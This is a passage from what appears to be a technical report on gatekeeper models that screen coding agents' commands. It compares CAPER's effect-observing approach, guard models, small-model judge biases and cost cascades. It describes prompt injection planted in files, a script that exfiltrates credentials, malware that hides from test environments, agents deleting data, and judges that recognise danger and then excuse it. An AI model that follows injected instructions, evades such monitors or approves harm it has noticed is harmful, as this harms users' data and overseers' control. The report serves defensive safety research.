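4. The gatekeeper receives the user's task, the conversation, the command and the report.
5. If the gatekeeper approves, CAPER keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If it blocks the command, CAPER restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

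In one SABER task, the agent runs a script named `check-deps.py`, apparently to check the project's dependencies. The script also reads a credentials file and tries to send data out. The raw record of this run is 165 KB. The report is 3.4 KB, which is short enough for the gatekeeper to read at every step.

An agent can use the reason for a block to change its approach, as it did in one YoloFS-Ext task. The user asked for a database migration through `make migrate`, which also deletes three tables. Auto mode allowed the command. CAPER's report showed the database shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the gatekeeper blocked the command because data was being lost without a backup. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

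CAPER can undo only what happens inside the container, but a command such as `git push origin --delete` deletes branches on a server. With the network off, the report would show an attempt to connect but not which branches the command would delete. A malicious program could also detect the test environment and do nothing harmful until later. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to CAPER in this way.

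### What the CAPER comparison shows

SABER's 682 tasks test a wider range of harm than YoloFS-Ext does. In 275, somebody has planted instructions in files or tool outputs. In another 174, the request is reasonable, but the agent could easily make a mistake in carrying it out. In the remaining 233, the user explicitly asks for something that the state of the project shows to be dangerous. A task counts as harmful if its specific harm occurs, such as a leaked credential or deleted data.

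All systems in this table used GLM-5.3-Flash as the main agent and ran each task once.

| System | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gatekeeper | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
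| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

CAPER's result on SABER is 6.7%, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for the six other systems. YoloFS, a file system for agents, also observes what a command does, but it shows the main agent the changes afterwards and relies on the agent to undo them. The agent can't undo a password leak, and in 36 of the 102 dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks it didn't undo anything.

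The researchers corrected SABER's scoring before comparing the systems. The original rules wrongly counted some commands as harmful, such as treating `rm a; ls X` as a command to delete X. The corrections lowered CAPER's harm rate from 9.0% to 6.7% and auto mode's from 16.0% to 14.8%. CAPER's rate fell more, but CAPER also ranked first under the original rules.

For this comparison, the researchers set auto mode's gatekeeper to GPT-5.6 Luna, the same OpenAI model that CAPER used, whereas Claude Code's default was Sonnet 5. The 14.8% therefore reflects Anthropic's procedure with another company's model. Sonnet 5 might do better on SABER, but on YoloFS-Ext it would lack the same evidence.

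Using one model for both makes the comparison informative about procedure. The fairest pair is auto mode and CAPER inside Claude Code, since the agent, gatekeeper model and surrounding program are the same. With CAPER, harm on SABER fell from 14.8% to 10.0%, and on YoloFS-Ext it dropped from 62.7% to 6.9%. But CAPER also has its own prompt and gives the gatekeeper tool outputs, so the report of effects may not explain the whole difference. A separate test on YoloFS-Ext isolates it by changing only what CAPER's gatekeeper receives:

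| What GPT-5.6 Luna received | Harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with effects predicted from the code | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without evidence, this gatekeeper prevented much of the harm by blocking most of the harmless tools too. Predicting the tools' effects from their code reduced harm further but didn't reduce the false blocks. The model blocked every harmless compiled program, which was unavoidable because it couldn't read them. But it also blocked 46% of the harmless scripts, whose code it could read. A more capable model might have recognized that those scripts were safe.

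The gatekeeper's capability still matters when it has evidence. A weaker model given the observed effects blocked only 4.9% of the safe twins, but 33.3% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

### Moving a threshold to another benchmark

In strict mode, the guard model TS-Guard caught 89% of the dangerous AgentDojo steps in TS-Bench, but it blocked only 9% of the harmful commands in YoloFS-Ext. The two results are consistent, since TS-Guard learned to recognize malicious requests and injected instructions, and YoloFS-Ext has neither. It blocked something in 87% of the YoloFS-Ext tasks, but rarely the command that did the damage. Dangerous tasks ended in harm more often with TS-Guard than with no gatekeeper, possibly because it stopped the agent from inspecting the tools first.

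A gatekeeper's score can drop even between benchmarks with similar aims. DeAction, a gatekeeper for computer-use agents, reached 84% accuracy on the benchmark its developers published with it, but only 58% when Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan ran it on OSGuard with the same underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. On OSGuard, it detected 21% of the unsafe actions, whereas Sonnet 4.5 with the researchers' own prompt detected 48%. DeAction would therefore meet an 80% accuracy threshold on its developers' benchmark but not on OSGuard.

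Whether a system meets a threshold for final harm also depends on the main agent. Without a gatekeeper, 19.7% of the SABER tasks ended in harm when GLM-5.3-Flash was the main agent and 52.7% when DeepSeek-V3.2 was. If a company required harm on SABER to stay below 20%, GLM-5.3-Flash would pass with no gatekeeper.

A gatekeeper can also score well without the ability the deployer cares about, which is judging whether the user authorized an action. When CAPER's gatekeeper received only the command and its observed effects, without the user's request, harm on YoloFS-Ext was 1.0% and it blocked no safe twins, a better result than with the full conversation. The gatekeeper does not need the request there because no user in the benchmark wants the hidden damage. In real work, a user may have asked for a deletion that the benchmark would count as damage, so even a perfect score on YoloFS-Ext would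 be no evidence that a gatekeeper can judge authorization.

An agent can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. Siu and colleagues examined 500 refusals by the agents in their authorization test. In 359 the agent cited the lack of authorization, in 50 it refused for an unrelated reason, and the remaining 91 were unclear. A refusal for an unrelated reason can still count as a pass if the test expected a refusal.

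Benchmark scores are most useful for comparing gatekeepers that judged the same actions with the same information. Even then, a deployer can expect a similar ranking only if their own tool gives the gatekeeper similar information and the main agent makes similar mistakes. Yang and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting a miss rate also state how they labeled the actions, what limits the requests contained, and what the gatekeeper could see of the targets. These details help a deployer interpret a failure. If people labeled the actions using the same information the gatekeeper had, as in OSGuard, a low score suggests a problem with the model or its prompt. If the labels depend on facts the gatekeeper couldn't see, a stronger model may also fail, and supplying those facts would help more.

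A deployer can also test a proposed threshold with deliberately bad gatekeepers, such as one that approves everything, one that blocks everything and one that isn't given the user's request. If any of them passes, the threshold is too weak to set a minimum capability.

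## How small models fail as judges, and where they do well

If a gatekeeper's mistakes were random, a tool could reduce them by asking more than once. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of missing any dangerous action, independently each time. The majority of three votes then misses

0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 ≈ 22%

of the dangerous actions, and more votes would lower the rate further. But suppose instead that the model always approves force-pushes and catches everything else, and that force-pushes make up 30% of the dangerous actions. It then misses 30% however often the tool asks. Voting even does harm if the model leans strongly toward approval. When each vote has a 75% chance of missing the danger, the majority of three misses 84%.

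Errors are systematic if they mostly go in the same direction or cluster on one kind of case. Systematic errors matter for the capability floor because a small model costs little to run, so it is tempting to collect many votes from it instead of using a model with better judgment.

Much of the evidence on such errors comes from code review, in which a judge decides whether a program meets a written requirement. This is only indirect evidence about permission decisions, because code review doesn't involve a user's consent. Comparisons within one model family are the most informative, since the models share a vendor and probably much of their training. Vendors rarely publish the size of their hosted models, so "small model" here usually means the cheaper one in a family.

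### Near-uniform answers

A model may give the same answer to almost every input when a task is too hard for it. In *BioFirewall*, Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) asked five models to screen 100 protein sequences that stood in for toxins and 100 benign ones. Three of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-next-80b and Claude Sonnet 5, flagged 1% to 5% of the toxin sequences and almost none of the benign ones.

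This is poor evidence that model size caused the failure, because Sonnet 5, the stronger Claude model, also failed. The task was also very different from judging a command, since the models received raw strings of amino acids. A classifier built for such data caught 63% of the same toxin sequences with a 1% false alarm rate.

How missing answers are counted also changes the result. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a verdict on only 29 of the 100 toxin sequences and flagged 38% of those. If every refusal counts as a block, as it would in a tool that fails closed, Opus blocks 82% of the toxin sequences and 18% of the benign ones.

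A small model can also produce uniform results because the program can't parse its answers. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that models with up to 32 billion parameters struggled to follow the required format when prompts and data became complex. Qwen3.5-9B had this problem in Jing and colleagues' permission test. The newest small models are more dependable. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), three Claude models each returned 270 verdicts, of which 5 were malformed for Haiku 5.5, 10 for Sonnet 5.5 and none for Opus 5.5.

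### Excess approval

The main study of excess approval, *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, October 2025), covers models that are now old. In it, 14 models judged feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, a pattern the researchers call agreeableness bias.

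Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepts 96% of the valid feedback and rejects 25% of the invalid feedback is right about 91% of the time, slightly worse than approving everything. Voting helped little. A majority vote of the 14 models rejected 19% of the invalid feedback, and rejecting an item when at least four models voted against it raised this to 31%.

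Some judges from that period were less biased toward approval. Meta's LlamaFirewall is an open-source defense for agents that Chennabasappa and Nikolaidis describe as in production at the company. It includes AlignmentCheck, a model that looks for signs that an attacker has redirected an agent. According to deeplearning.ai's *Cybersecurity for Agents*, AlignmentCheck caught 83% of the attacks in a private dataset, with a false-positive rate of 2.5%. This result isn't broken down by model size.

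Shen and colleagues compared the newest Claude models on a harder kind of code review. Agents had written 90 patches for the web framework Django. All 90 passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings and could read the code, run commands and write its own tests.

| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
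|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% |
| Opus 5.5 | Medium | 47% | 6% |
| Opus 5.5 | High | 45% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 65% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Medium | 60% | 9% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | High | 49% | 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | Low | 78% | 6% |
| Haiku 5.5 | Medium | 64% | 20% |
| Haiku 5.5 | High | 51% | 11% |

At low effort, Haiku accepted six more wrong patches than Opus. At high effort the difference was three patches out of 55, which could easily be chance. Haiku at high effort also accepted fewer wrong patches than Opus at low effort, so a buyer who compares only model names may pick the worse reviewer. At low effort, Opus judged 18 of the 90 patches without any written reasoning, while Haiku always reasoned before it answered. Opus approved all 18, and six of them were wrong.

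The errors were systematic. When the researchers had Opus review 20 patches a second time at high effort, it changed none of its verdicts. The choice of patch explained about 56% of the variation in what the reviewers caught, and the choice of model and effort about 5%. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort accepted 21 of those. If their errors had been independent, the overlap would have been about 13. Adding Haiku as a second reviewer with a veto would therefore have caught only five of the 26.

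Some of these acceptances may have been correct. A model that graded the cases afterwards judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original bug report did not require the behavior that the stricter test checks. Without those patches, too few remain to show that effort helped any of the three models. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer described the defect and approved the patch anyway. Anthropic found similar misses in its own gatekeeper, which often recognized the danger and then excused it.

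Two of the three authors work at Trust My Bot, whose software runs this kind of review before every code change. Their conclusion that no setting is a strong gate goes against the company's commercial interest.

### Excess blocking

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) found a much larger gap between models from the same family in the other kind of error, rejecting correct programs. The models reviewed short Python and Java programs, some correct and some with a planted bug. When the prompt asked for a verdict, an explanation and a fix, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6% of the correct programs and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8%. Qwen 3.8 Flash rejected 18.4%, and the stronger Qwen 3.7 Plus rejected 9.4%.

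Part of the gap comes from the prompt. Haiku's rate was 10.8% when Farrag asked only for a verdict. The longer prompt, which also asked for an explanation, added 7.8 points for Haiku but only 1.9 for Opus, so asking a small model to explain its decisions can make it stricter.

Errors in the benchmark's labels also make the gap hard to interpret. Farrag examined 135 programs that the benchmark counts as correct but at least one reviewer had rejected, and found real defects in 77. With corrected labels and the longer prompt, the average false-rejection rate of the six cheaper models in the study fell from 16.0% to 5.9%. The figures for Haiku and Opus use the uncorrected labels, so some of Haiku's extra rejections may be of programs with real defects that Opus overlooked.

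Haiku 5.5 was strict in one study and lenient in the other. The six cheaper models in Farrag's study, including Haiku, together accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs, whereas Haiku accepted at least half of the wrong Django patches. A planted bug in a short function is easier to see than a plausible mistake in a large project. Developers therefore need to measure a small model's bias on the actions it will judge before they can correct for it by making the prompt stricter or more lenient.

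A stronger model doesn't always reject fewer correct programs. Farrag also had OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-6.2 Astra, review a subset of the programs. It rejected 18.2% of the correct ones, compared with 16.8% for the cheaper GPT-6 Luna without tools. The agent could run the programs, but when it ran anything, it almost always ran its own rewritten version, which couldn't show whether the original worked.

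In Jing and colleagues' permission test, Qwen3.5-9B's only mistakes were also blocking what it should have allowed, once its output was readable. It was as safe as the larger Qwen model, which made no mistakes, but less useful.

### Misread authorization

A judge can understand what happened and still apply the wrong standard. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), which tests agents that use risky third-party add-ons, compared three small models as judges of the agents' behavior. The written rule counted an attempt at a forbidden action as dangerous even if the attempt failed. Claude Haiku 4.5 often judged by whether harm had occurred instead, so it treated such attempts as harmless when the call had failed or looked as if it only read data.

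The same mistake would be serious in a gatekeeper, which must judge whether the user permitted a step before it happens. But a small model can avoid the mistake. GPT-5.1-codex-mini applied the rule most literally of the three judges, and the researchers chose it for their benchmark.

There is little evidence on whether larger models in the same family judge consent better. In Yang and colleagues' Codex test, GPT-5.6 Sol did no better than the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna. But the comparison mostly covered actions that broke unstated rules, so it doesn't show whether Sol is better at deciding what a vague remark permits when the rules are clear.

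### Sensitivity to the wording of the rules

A gatekeeper should change its verdict when the policy changes, but not when only the wording does. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested this by having four inexpensive models from different companies, including Claude Haiku 4.5, judge recorded agent runs.

They rewrote a safety policy in ways that left its meaning intact, and three people checked each rewrite. One kind of rewrite changed the sentence structure, another swapped "must not" for "is prohibited from", and a third moved an exception from the middle of a rule to a separate section at the front. Models sometimes change their answers even when the prompt stays the same, so the researchers subtracted that noise:

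excess flips = share of verdicts that change after a rewrite − share that change when the same prompt runs again.

If 12% of verdicts change after a rewrite and 3% change on a rerun, the wording accounts for the 9-point difference. The largest difference the researchers measured was 9.1 points. For three of the four models, moving an exception had the largest effect. Claude Code's gatekeeper policy contains dozens of rules with many exceptions, and even an edit meant only to tidy such a policy could change a small gatekeeper's verdicts.

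The models responded to the policy. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict version with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of the verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. But the models also flipped verdicts after rewrites that kept the meaning, and such flips on clear cases made up 18% to 43% of all flips.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, flipped its verdict no more often when the researchers rephrased the policy than when they reran the same wording. This is some of the best evidence that capability makes a judge more stable, though Sol isn't a direct sibling of any of the small models tested. Of Sol's flips, 31% were on clear cases where only the wording had changed, but these may be the same ordinary noise that causes flips on reruns.

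### Small models with well-written rules

The strongest evidence for small gatekeepers comes from a study of tool calls, *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026), which tested 22 hosted decision models and two general models from Google. A decision model takes a description of a situation and a list of questions and returns a probability for each question, without writing any text. Beno has a commercial interest in the result because he works for Agent Approve, which is building a product on such models, but he has released the data and code.

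The dataset contains 2,643 synthetic tool calls, such as shell commands, file edits and messages to colleagues. It also includes harmless look-alikes, such as a dry run, a move to the trash, or a deletion that appears only in a quoted note. GPT-6 wrote and labeled the calls, and Claude Opus 5.5 labeled them again without access to the first labels. The main test uses 1,108 calls that Beno set aside before running any model, and checks each one against 23 hazard rules, such as "permanently deletes data".

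Beno gave each model the rules in two forms. One had a single sentence per rule, and the other added examples of what the rule does and doesn't cover. The examples raised recall on all 23 models still available for this comparison, by between 5.5 and 26.1 points. Recall for Jev 1.14, a decision model from TypeSafe, rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, while the share of harmless actions it would have interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. False alarms add up quickly in this design because the model checks every action against 23 rules, and one mistaken match is enough to interrupt the user.

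Judging by the models' names, several vendors offer a stronger and a weaker decision model. Each pair below lists the stronger model first.

| Model | Recall, one-sentence rules | Recall, with examples | Harmless actions interrupted, one-sentence rules | Harmless actions interrupted, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 89.3% | 98.6% | 11.5% | 6.3% |
| Perplexity Decider Flash v1.2 | 70.9% | 93.2% | 23.0% | 10.7% |
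| Clef | 74.5% | 96.3% | 11.9% | 2.4% |
| Clef Flash | 54.0% | 80.1% | 12.3% | 11.1% |
| Liquid d1-ultra | 88.3% | 98.1% | 16.3% | 6.0% |
| Liquid d1 | 83.9% | 96.8% | 28.6% | 24.2% |
| Solar Decide | 71.7% | 80.7% | 33.7% | 26.6% |
| Solar Decide Flash | 67.5% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 38.5% |

The weaker models were worse at telling hazards from harmless actions. In every pair of related models, the weaker one missed more hazards and also interrupted more harmless work, with either form of the rules. A stricter or more lenient threshold can't explain both, because it would reduce one error and increase the other.

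Clear rules helped the weaker models a great deal, but those models still missed more hazards than the stronger ones. With one-sentence rules, Clef Flash missed 46% of the hazards and Clef missed 25.5%, a ratio of about 1.8. With examples, the two models missed 19.9% and 3.7%, a ratio of more than five. The ratio also grew in the other three pairs. An organization with a vague policy may therefore see little difference between two gatekeepers, then a large one after it improves the policy.

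Weaker models also depended more on the exact form of the examples. When Beno replaced the names of commands and tools with general descriptions of what they do, recall changed by at most half a point on the ten strongest models but fell by 2 to 10 points on six weaker ones. Clef Flash lost 10 points without the names and 6.4 when Beno rewrote the examples as ordinary prose.

These results may not fully apply to a gatekeeper such as Claude Code's, because the models in the main test saw the tool call and basic facts such as the working directory, but not the user's request. They were deciding whether a command falls under a rule, which is easier than deciding whether the user authorized it. The examples also came from models that had read the rulebook behind the labels, so the examples showed the decision models where the labelers had set the boundaries. An operator who writes a policy can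 also show a model where the boundaries are, but only those the operator has already thought about.

The study also doesn't compare these models with a large general model used as a gatekeeper. The two general models it includes, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite, are lightweight. They reached 92.5% and 88.8% with examples, while seven decision models reached at least 98%.

The gains carried over to new situations. On 320 tool calls from 16 scenarios that Beno added after the first studies, examples raised recall for 22 of the 23 models. Jev, a very good decision model, improved from 84.6% to 95.6% recall but still missed 4.4% of rule matches in these unfamiliar cases.

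Choosing a different model didn't help when part of the action was missing. Beno cut off 20 very long tool calls after the first 16 kilobytes, and ten models that had caught every hazard in the full versions all dropped to 65.2% because the hazard was in the part they never received. CAPER's gatekeeper similarly needed evidence of what a command does.

### Training a small model for the job

A developer can also train a small model to apply written policies. Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues did this at the bank Capital One in *ADAGUARD* (2026), using two open models of about four billion parameters. AdaGuard receives a user's message and a list of policies, which can change with every request, and checks whether the message violates each one.

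In the first stage of training, the model imitated example verdicts and explanations for policies that the researchers had generated from public safety datasets. In the second, it judged more cases and received rewards for correct verdicts. The reward also depended on whether reasoning helped. Each time the model reasoned about a policy, the researchers obtained a second verdict without reasoning and compared the two. The model gained 1.5 points if reasoning had corrected a mistake and lost 1.25 if it had made a correct verdict wrong. If reasoning made no difference on an easy case, the model received slightly less than the normal reward.

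Training made a large difference even with the same number of parameters. The scores below are per-policy F1 on test categories held out of training.

| Base model | Before training | After imitation | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 74.8 | 76.5 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron Nano 4B | 26.8 | 46.3 | 64.5 |

Across all the benchmarks, the Gemma version of AdaGuard averaged 90.3 when it could choose whether to reason, the same as Gemma-4-26B, a general model with more than six times as many parameters. The 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS Safeguard scored 90.5 at low effort. Some older guard models did much worse despite being larger than AdaGuard, including Llama Guard 3 with eight billion parameters (74.6) and ShieldGemma with nine billion (55.0).

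Reasoning did not always help. GPT-OSS Safeguard scored 90.5 at low reasoning effort but 82.0 at high effort, the opposite of what Shen and colleagues found for code review. When the Gemma version of AdaGuard used reasoning, it corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of cases and made a correct one wrong in about 17%. Reasoning helped mostly on hard policies. Anyone choosing a gatekeeper therefore has to test the effort setting as well as the model.

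AdaGuard judges messages from users, not actions by agents, so its scores don't directly show that a 4B model can decide permissions. Its test policies also came from the same automated process as its training policies, and real company policies may be messier. Guard models often do poorly outside the distinction they learned. None of the specialized models in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* was suitable as a general judge with custom criteria, although Granite 3 Guardian did well on four of six datasets that matched its training. Kazemi Rad and colleagues partly avoided this limit by training on many different written policies, which taught the model to apply whatever policy it receives.

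### What best predicts success

Parameter count is the weakest predictor of how well a model judges. AdaGuard's two base models are about the same size, yet one scored nearly three times as high as the other before training and was still well ahead afterward. Among Farrag's six cheaper reviewers, the false-rejection rate with the longer prompt ranged from 5.2% for GLM 5.3 Flash to 27.4% for GPT-6 Luna, a wider gap than between Haiku and Opus. Parameter count can also mislead because some large models use only part of their parameters for each word they process.

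General capability is more informative, especially within one model family. The stronger model in a family usually did better in Farrag's and Beno's studies, and GPT-5.6 Sol was less sensitive to rewording than the small judges were. But a strong model can still be a biased judge. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 12 kinds of bias and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, remained highly susceptible to several. The same model can also rank very differently on different tasks. GPT-6 Luna was the strictest of Farrag's six reviewers, but as the model behind OpenAI's Decisions API, it was among the best in Beno's test, where it had 98.5% recall and interrupted 11.5% of harmless actions.

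Training for the task predicts a small model's success as a judge better than general capability does, if the training matches the decision the gatekeeper has to make. Such training can achieve a lot, as AdaGuard and the best decision models show. But little of the gain may carry over to other settings, since TS-Guard's performance collapsed from one benchmark to another.

Policy wording has the most consistent effect. In all four of Beno's pairs, the weaker model with examples had higher recall than the stronger model without them. Clef Flash, for instance, reached 80.1% with examples, while Clef reached 74.5% with one-sentence rules. The weaker model interrupted less harmless work in two pairs and more in the other two. Yang and colleagues found an even larger effect on authorization when they stated the missing rules. An organization choosing between a better policy and the next model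 up should therefore improve the policy first, then compare models with the improved policy.

Errors about consent may be an exception, since Anthropic found no rewording of its gatekeeper's prompt that was worth the drawbacks. A policy that requires explicit permission for force-pushes can't list every remark that might count as permission. Judging those remarks may depend more on general capability than matching a command to a rule does.

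## How cost and latency affect the choice

A tool can lower the cost of automatic review by using a cheaper gatekeeper or by sending its current one fewer actions. Sending fewer actions is usually the better place to start, because the gatekeeper still judges the remaining actions as well as before.

### Cutting the number of reviews

In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot, the sandbox left the gatekeeper 720 of 10,000 actions to review, which cut the cost of review to about a fourteenth. To save as much by switching models, OpenAI would have needed one priced at about a fourteenth as much. Users also benefited, because manual approval would have interrupted them for each of the 720 actions. Trębacz and colleagues count seven denials. Codex then found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

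If too many routine actions still reach the gatekeeper, OpenAI advises users to adjust the sandbox instead of teaching the gatekeeper to approve them. For example, a user can make a scratch folder writable or allow a precise command such as `cargo test`. A rule that allows every command beginning with `python` would avoid more reviews but remove much of the protection.

Claude Code makes this choice for the user. In auto mode, it suspends rules that allow any shell command, any Python script or a package manager's run commands, then restores them when the session leaves that mode. Nearly half of users had written such a rule, so Anthropic accepted many extra reviews for the sake of security. Commands allowed by narrow rules, such as one for `npm test`, still skip the gatekeeper. So do most edits inside the project folder, which Anthropic justifies on the grounds that users can review them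 through version control. Exempting these edits saves reviews, but Ji and colleagues found agents making unauthorized changes through such edits.

One review can also cover several steps. When a sandboxed command needs the network, Claude Code's gatekeeper judges the command together with the hosts it names, and the program then checks each connection against the approved list without calling a model. In Code Mode, Claude writes code that calls several tools, and according to Anthropic, the gatekeeper reviews the code once but not the calls inside it. Reviewing the code this way is harder for a weak gatekeeper, which has to predict what the code will do.

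### Caching and the price of a review

A gatekeeper mostly rereads its policy and the earlier part of the session. With prompt caching, the provider stores its processing of that text and charges less when it is sent again. In March 2026, OpenAI changed the Codex gatekeeper to reuse one reviewer session for successive approvals, which keeps the cache usable and avoids start-up delays, according to a commit message reproduced on Navigara's *Charley Cunningham* page. Codex clears the reviewer's history before each review so that earlier verdicts can't influence the next one.

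The table below shows how much caching affects the cost of a hypothetical review with 20,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. It uses list prices from Anthropic's *Pricing* page and OpenAI's rate card for Enterprise customers, as of autumn 2026. In the last column, 18,000 of the input tokens come from the cache.

| Gatekeeper | Input and output price per million tokens | 1,000 reviews, no cache | 1,000 reviews, cached |
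|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 and $0.50 | $2.25 | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 and $1.20 | $4.60 | $1.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2 and $12 | $46.00 | $13.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 and $10 | $45.00 | $13.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 and $10 | $45.00 | $11.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 and $20 | $90.00 | $23.60 |

Caching cuts the cost of a Sonnet 5 review by about 70% without changing the model. It also narrows some of the price gaps between models, because Anthropic gives its newer models a larger discount on cached text. A million cached tokens cost $0.20 on Sonnet 5, Opus 5.5 and even Fable 5.2, and $0.10 on Sonnet 5.5. At these prices, Sonnet 5.5 would be a slightly cheaper gatekeeper than Sonnet 5, so list prices don't explain why Anthropic still uses the older model.

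The cheapest models still cost far less than the others, though the gap can shrink in long sessions. Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token once a request exceeds 100,000 tokens, and the higher price applies to the whole request, including the cached part. Prices also change quickly. Anthropic canceled a price increase for Sonnet 5 planned for September, and Google will double its price for Gemini 3.7 Flash on January 1, 2027.

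### The arithmetic of a cascade

Claude Code's two checks save money by reserving written reasoning for actions that the quick check flags. Let c₁ be the cost of the quick check and c₂ the cost of the slower review. In Anthropic's March test the quick check flagged 8.5% of real calls, so the average cost per harmless action is

c₁ + 0.085 × c₂.

Almost all actions are harmless, so this is close to the average for all actions. With Sonnet 5 and the cached request from the table, c₁ is about $0.0086, since the answer is a single token. The slower review rereads the same prompt with a different final instruction, so Anthropic gets nearly all of the review's input from the cache, and c₂ is about $0.009. The average is $0.0094, compared with $0.0136 if the gatekeeper reasoned about every action. This saves only about 31% because the quick check also has to read the whole transcript. The time saved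 is probably greater, since a model takes much longer to write out its reasoning than to produce one token.

The second stage also changes the errors. It reduced false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4%, which means that it removed about 95% of them:

(8.5 − 0.4)/8.5 ≈ 0.95.

But it also cleared some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. On the 52 real overeager actions, the quick check caught 93.4% and the full cascade caught 83%, so the second stage let through about 11% of what the first had stopped:

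(93.4 − 83)/93.4 ≈ 0.11.

On the synthetic data leaks, the same calculation gives only 4%. This fits Anthropic's finding that the gatekeeper's main weakness is judging consent, since reasoning can lead the model to infer permission that nobody gave. That mistake is less likely with a leak to an outside server.

A developer might try to save more by running the first stage on a cheaper model. The second stage never sees an action that the first one approves, so the cascade misses at least as much as its first stage does. If the first stage misses a share m₁ and the second clears 11% of the rest, the total miss rate is

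m₁ + (1 − m₁) × 0.11.

With Anthropic's m₁ of 6.6%, this gives 17%. A cheaper first stage that missed 20% would raise it to 29%, and even a better second model couldn't catch what the first stage had missed. A cascade therefore needs a capable first stage, or at least one that rarely approves anything dangerous.

Using a cheaper model for the first stage may not save money. Two different models can't share a cache, so a Sonnet 5 review after a Haiku 5.5 check would read the transcript at full price, for about $0.045. If Haiku flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, the average cost would fall to about $0.0043, less than half that of the all-Sonnet cascade. If it flagged more than about 20%, the mixed cascade would cost more. In Beno's test with one-sentence rules, several cheap models flagged more than that.

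### Sending only the doubtful cases to a stronger model

If a gatekeeper estimates the probability that an action is dangerous, instead of answering yes or no, the tool can approve actions below a low threshold, deny those above a high one, and send everything in between to a stronger model.

ProCreations' *auto-1b* is a small open model for which its developer recommends this arrangement. It has about one billion parameters and runs on the user's own graphics card. It reads the user's request, the agent's earlier steps with their results, and the proposed call, and returns the probability that the call should be denied. ProCreations compared it with general models on 3,000 synthetic cases, using a single threshold of 0.5:

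| Gatekeeper | Miss rate | False-block rate | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| auto-1b | 4.1% | 3.2% | 0.01 s |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.9% | 1.4% | 3.09 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.1% | 0.6% | 5.64 s |

Suppose that 90% of calls fall clearly on one side or the other and Luna judges the rest. The average check then takes

0.01 + 0.10 × 3.09 ≈ 0.32 seconds,

about a tenth of the time that Luna would need to judge everything. The 90% is invented, because ProCreations recommends no specific thresholds and doesn't report how many calls would fall between them.

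Some examples show how the thresholds work, although ProCreations ran them on a smaller version of the model. A call to list calendar events scored 0.025. A call to delete all users, when the user had asked about their calendar, scored 0.980. With thresholds of 0.05 and 0.95, the first call would run and the second would be blocked, both without further checks. A call to a tool named `db-drop-and-recreate`, after the user had asked for a database migration, scored 0.105. This is a good case to escalate, as the lower threshold would require, because a request for a migration doesn't clearly permit dropping the database. Under the single threshold the call would run, which ProCreations presents as correct.

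Escalation can't correct a mistake the small model makes confidently. If auto-1b gives a destructive command a score of 0.02, the command runs without being sent to the stronger model. The small model missed 11.4% of destructive file operations and 8.5% of irreversible actions on remote systems, but only 0.8% of prompt injections. A developer could therefore send all deletions to the stronger model, whatever their score, and rely on the small one elsewhere.

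The stronger model also has to be better at the cases it receives. Luna missed slightly more dangerous calls than auto-1b, about 69 to 57 out of roughly 1,400, though the difference may be due to chance. These results don't show that sending doubtful cases to Luna would reduce the misses. The test also favored auto-1b, because ProCreations trained it on 712,000 examples that follow the same decision rule as the test cases. ProCreations hasn't measured auto-1b on real agent traffic.

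Compressing a small model can save more memory but may change its verdicts. Storing auto-1b's parameters in 16 bits each instead of 32 halved its memory use, and one of the two 16-bit formats changed none of the 3,000 verdicts. Reducing them to 8 bits changed about one verdict in 20. ProCreations advises against using the 8-bit version as a gatekeeper.

### What waiting costs

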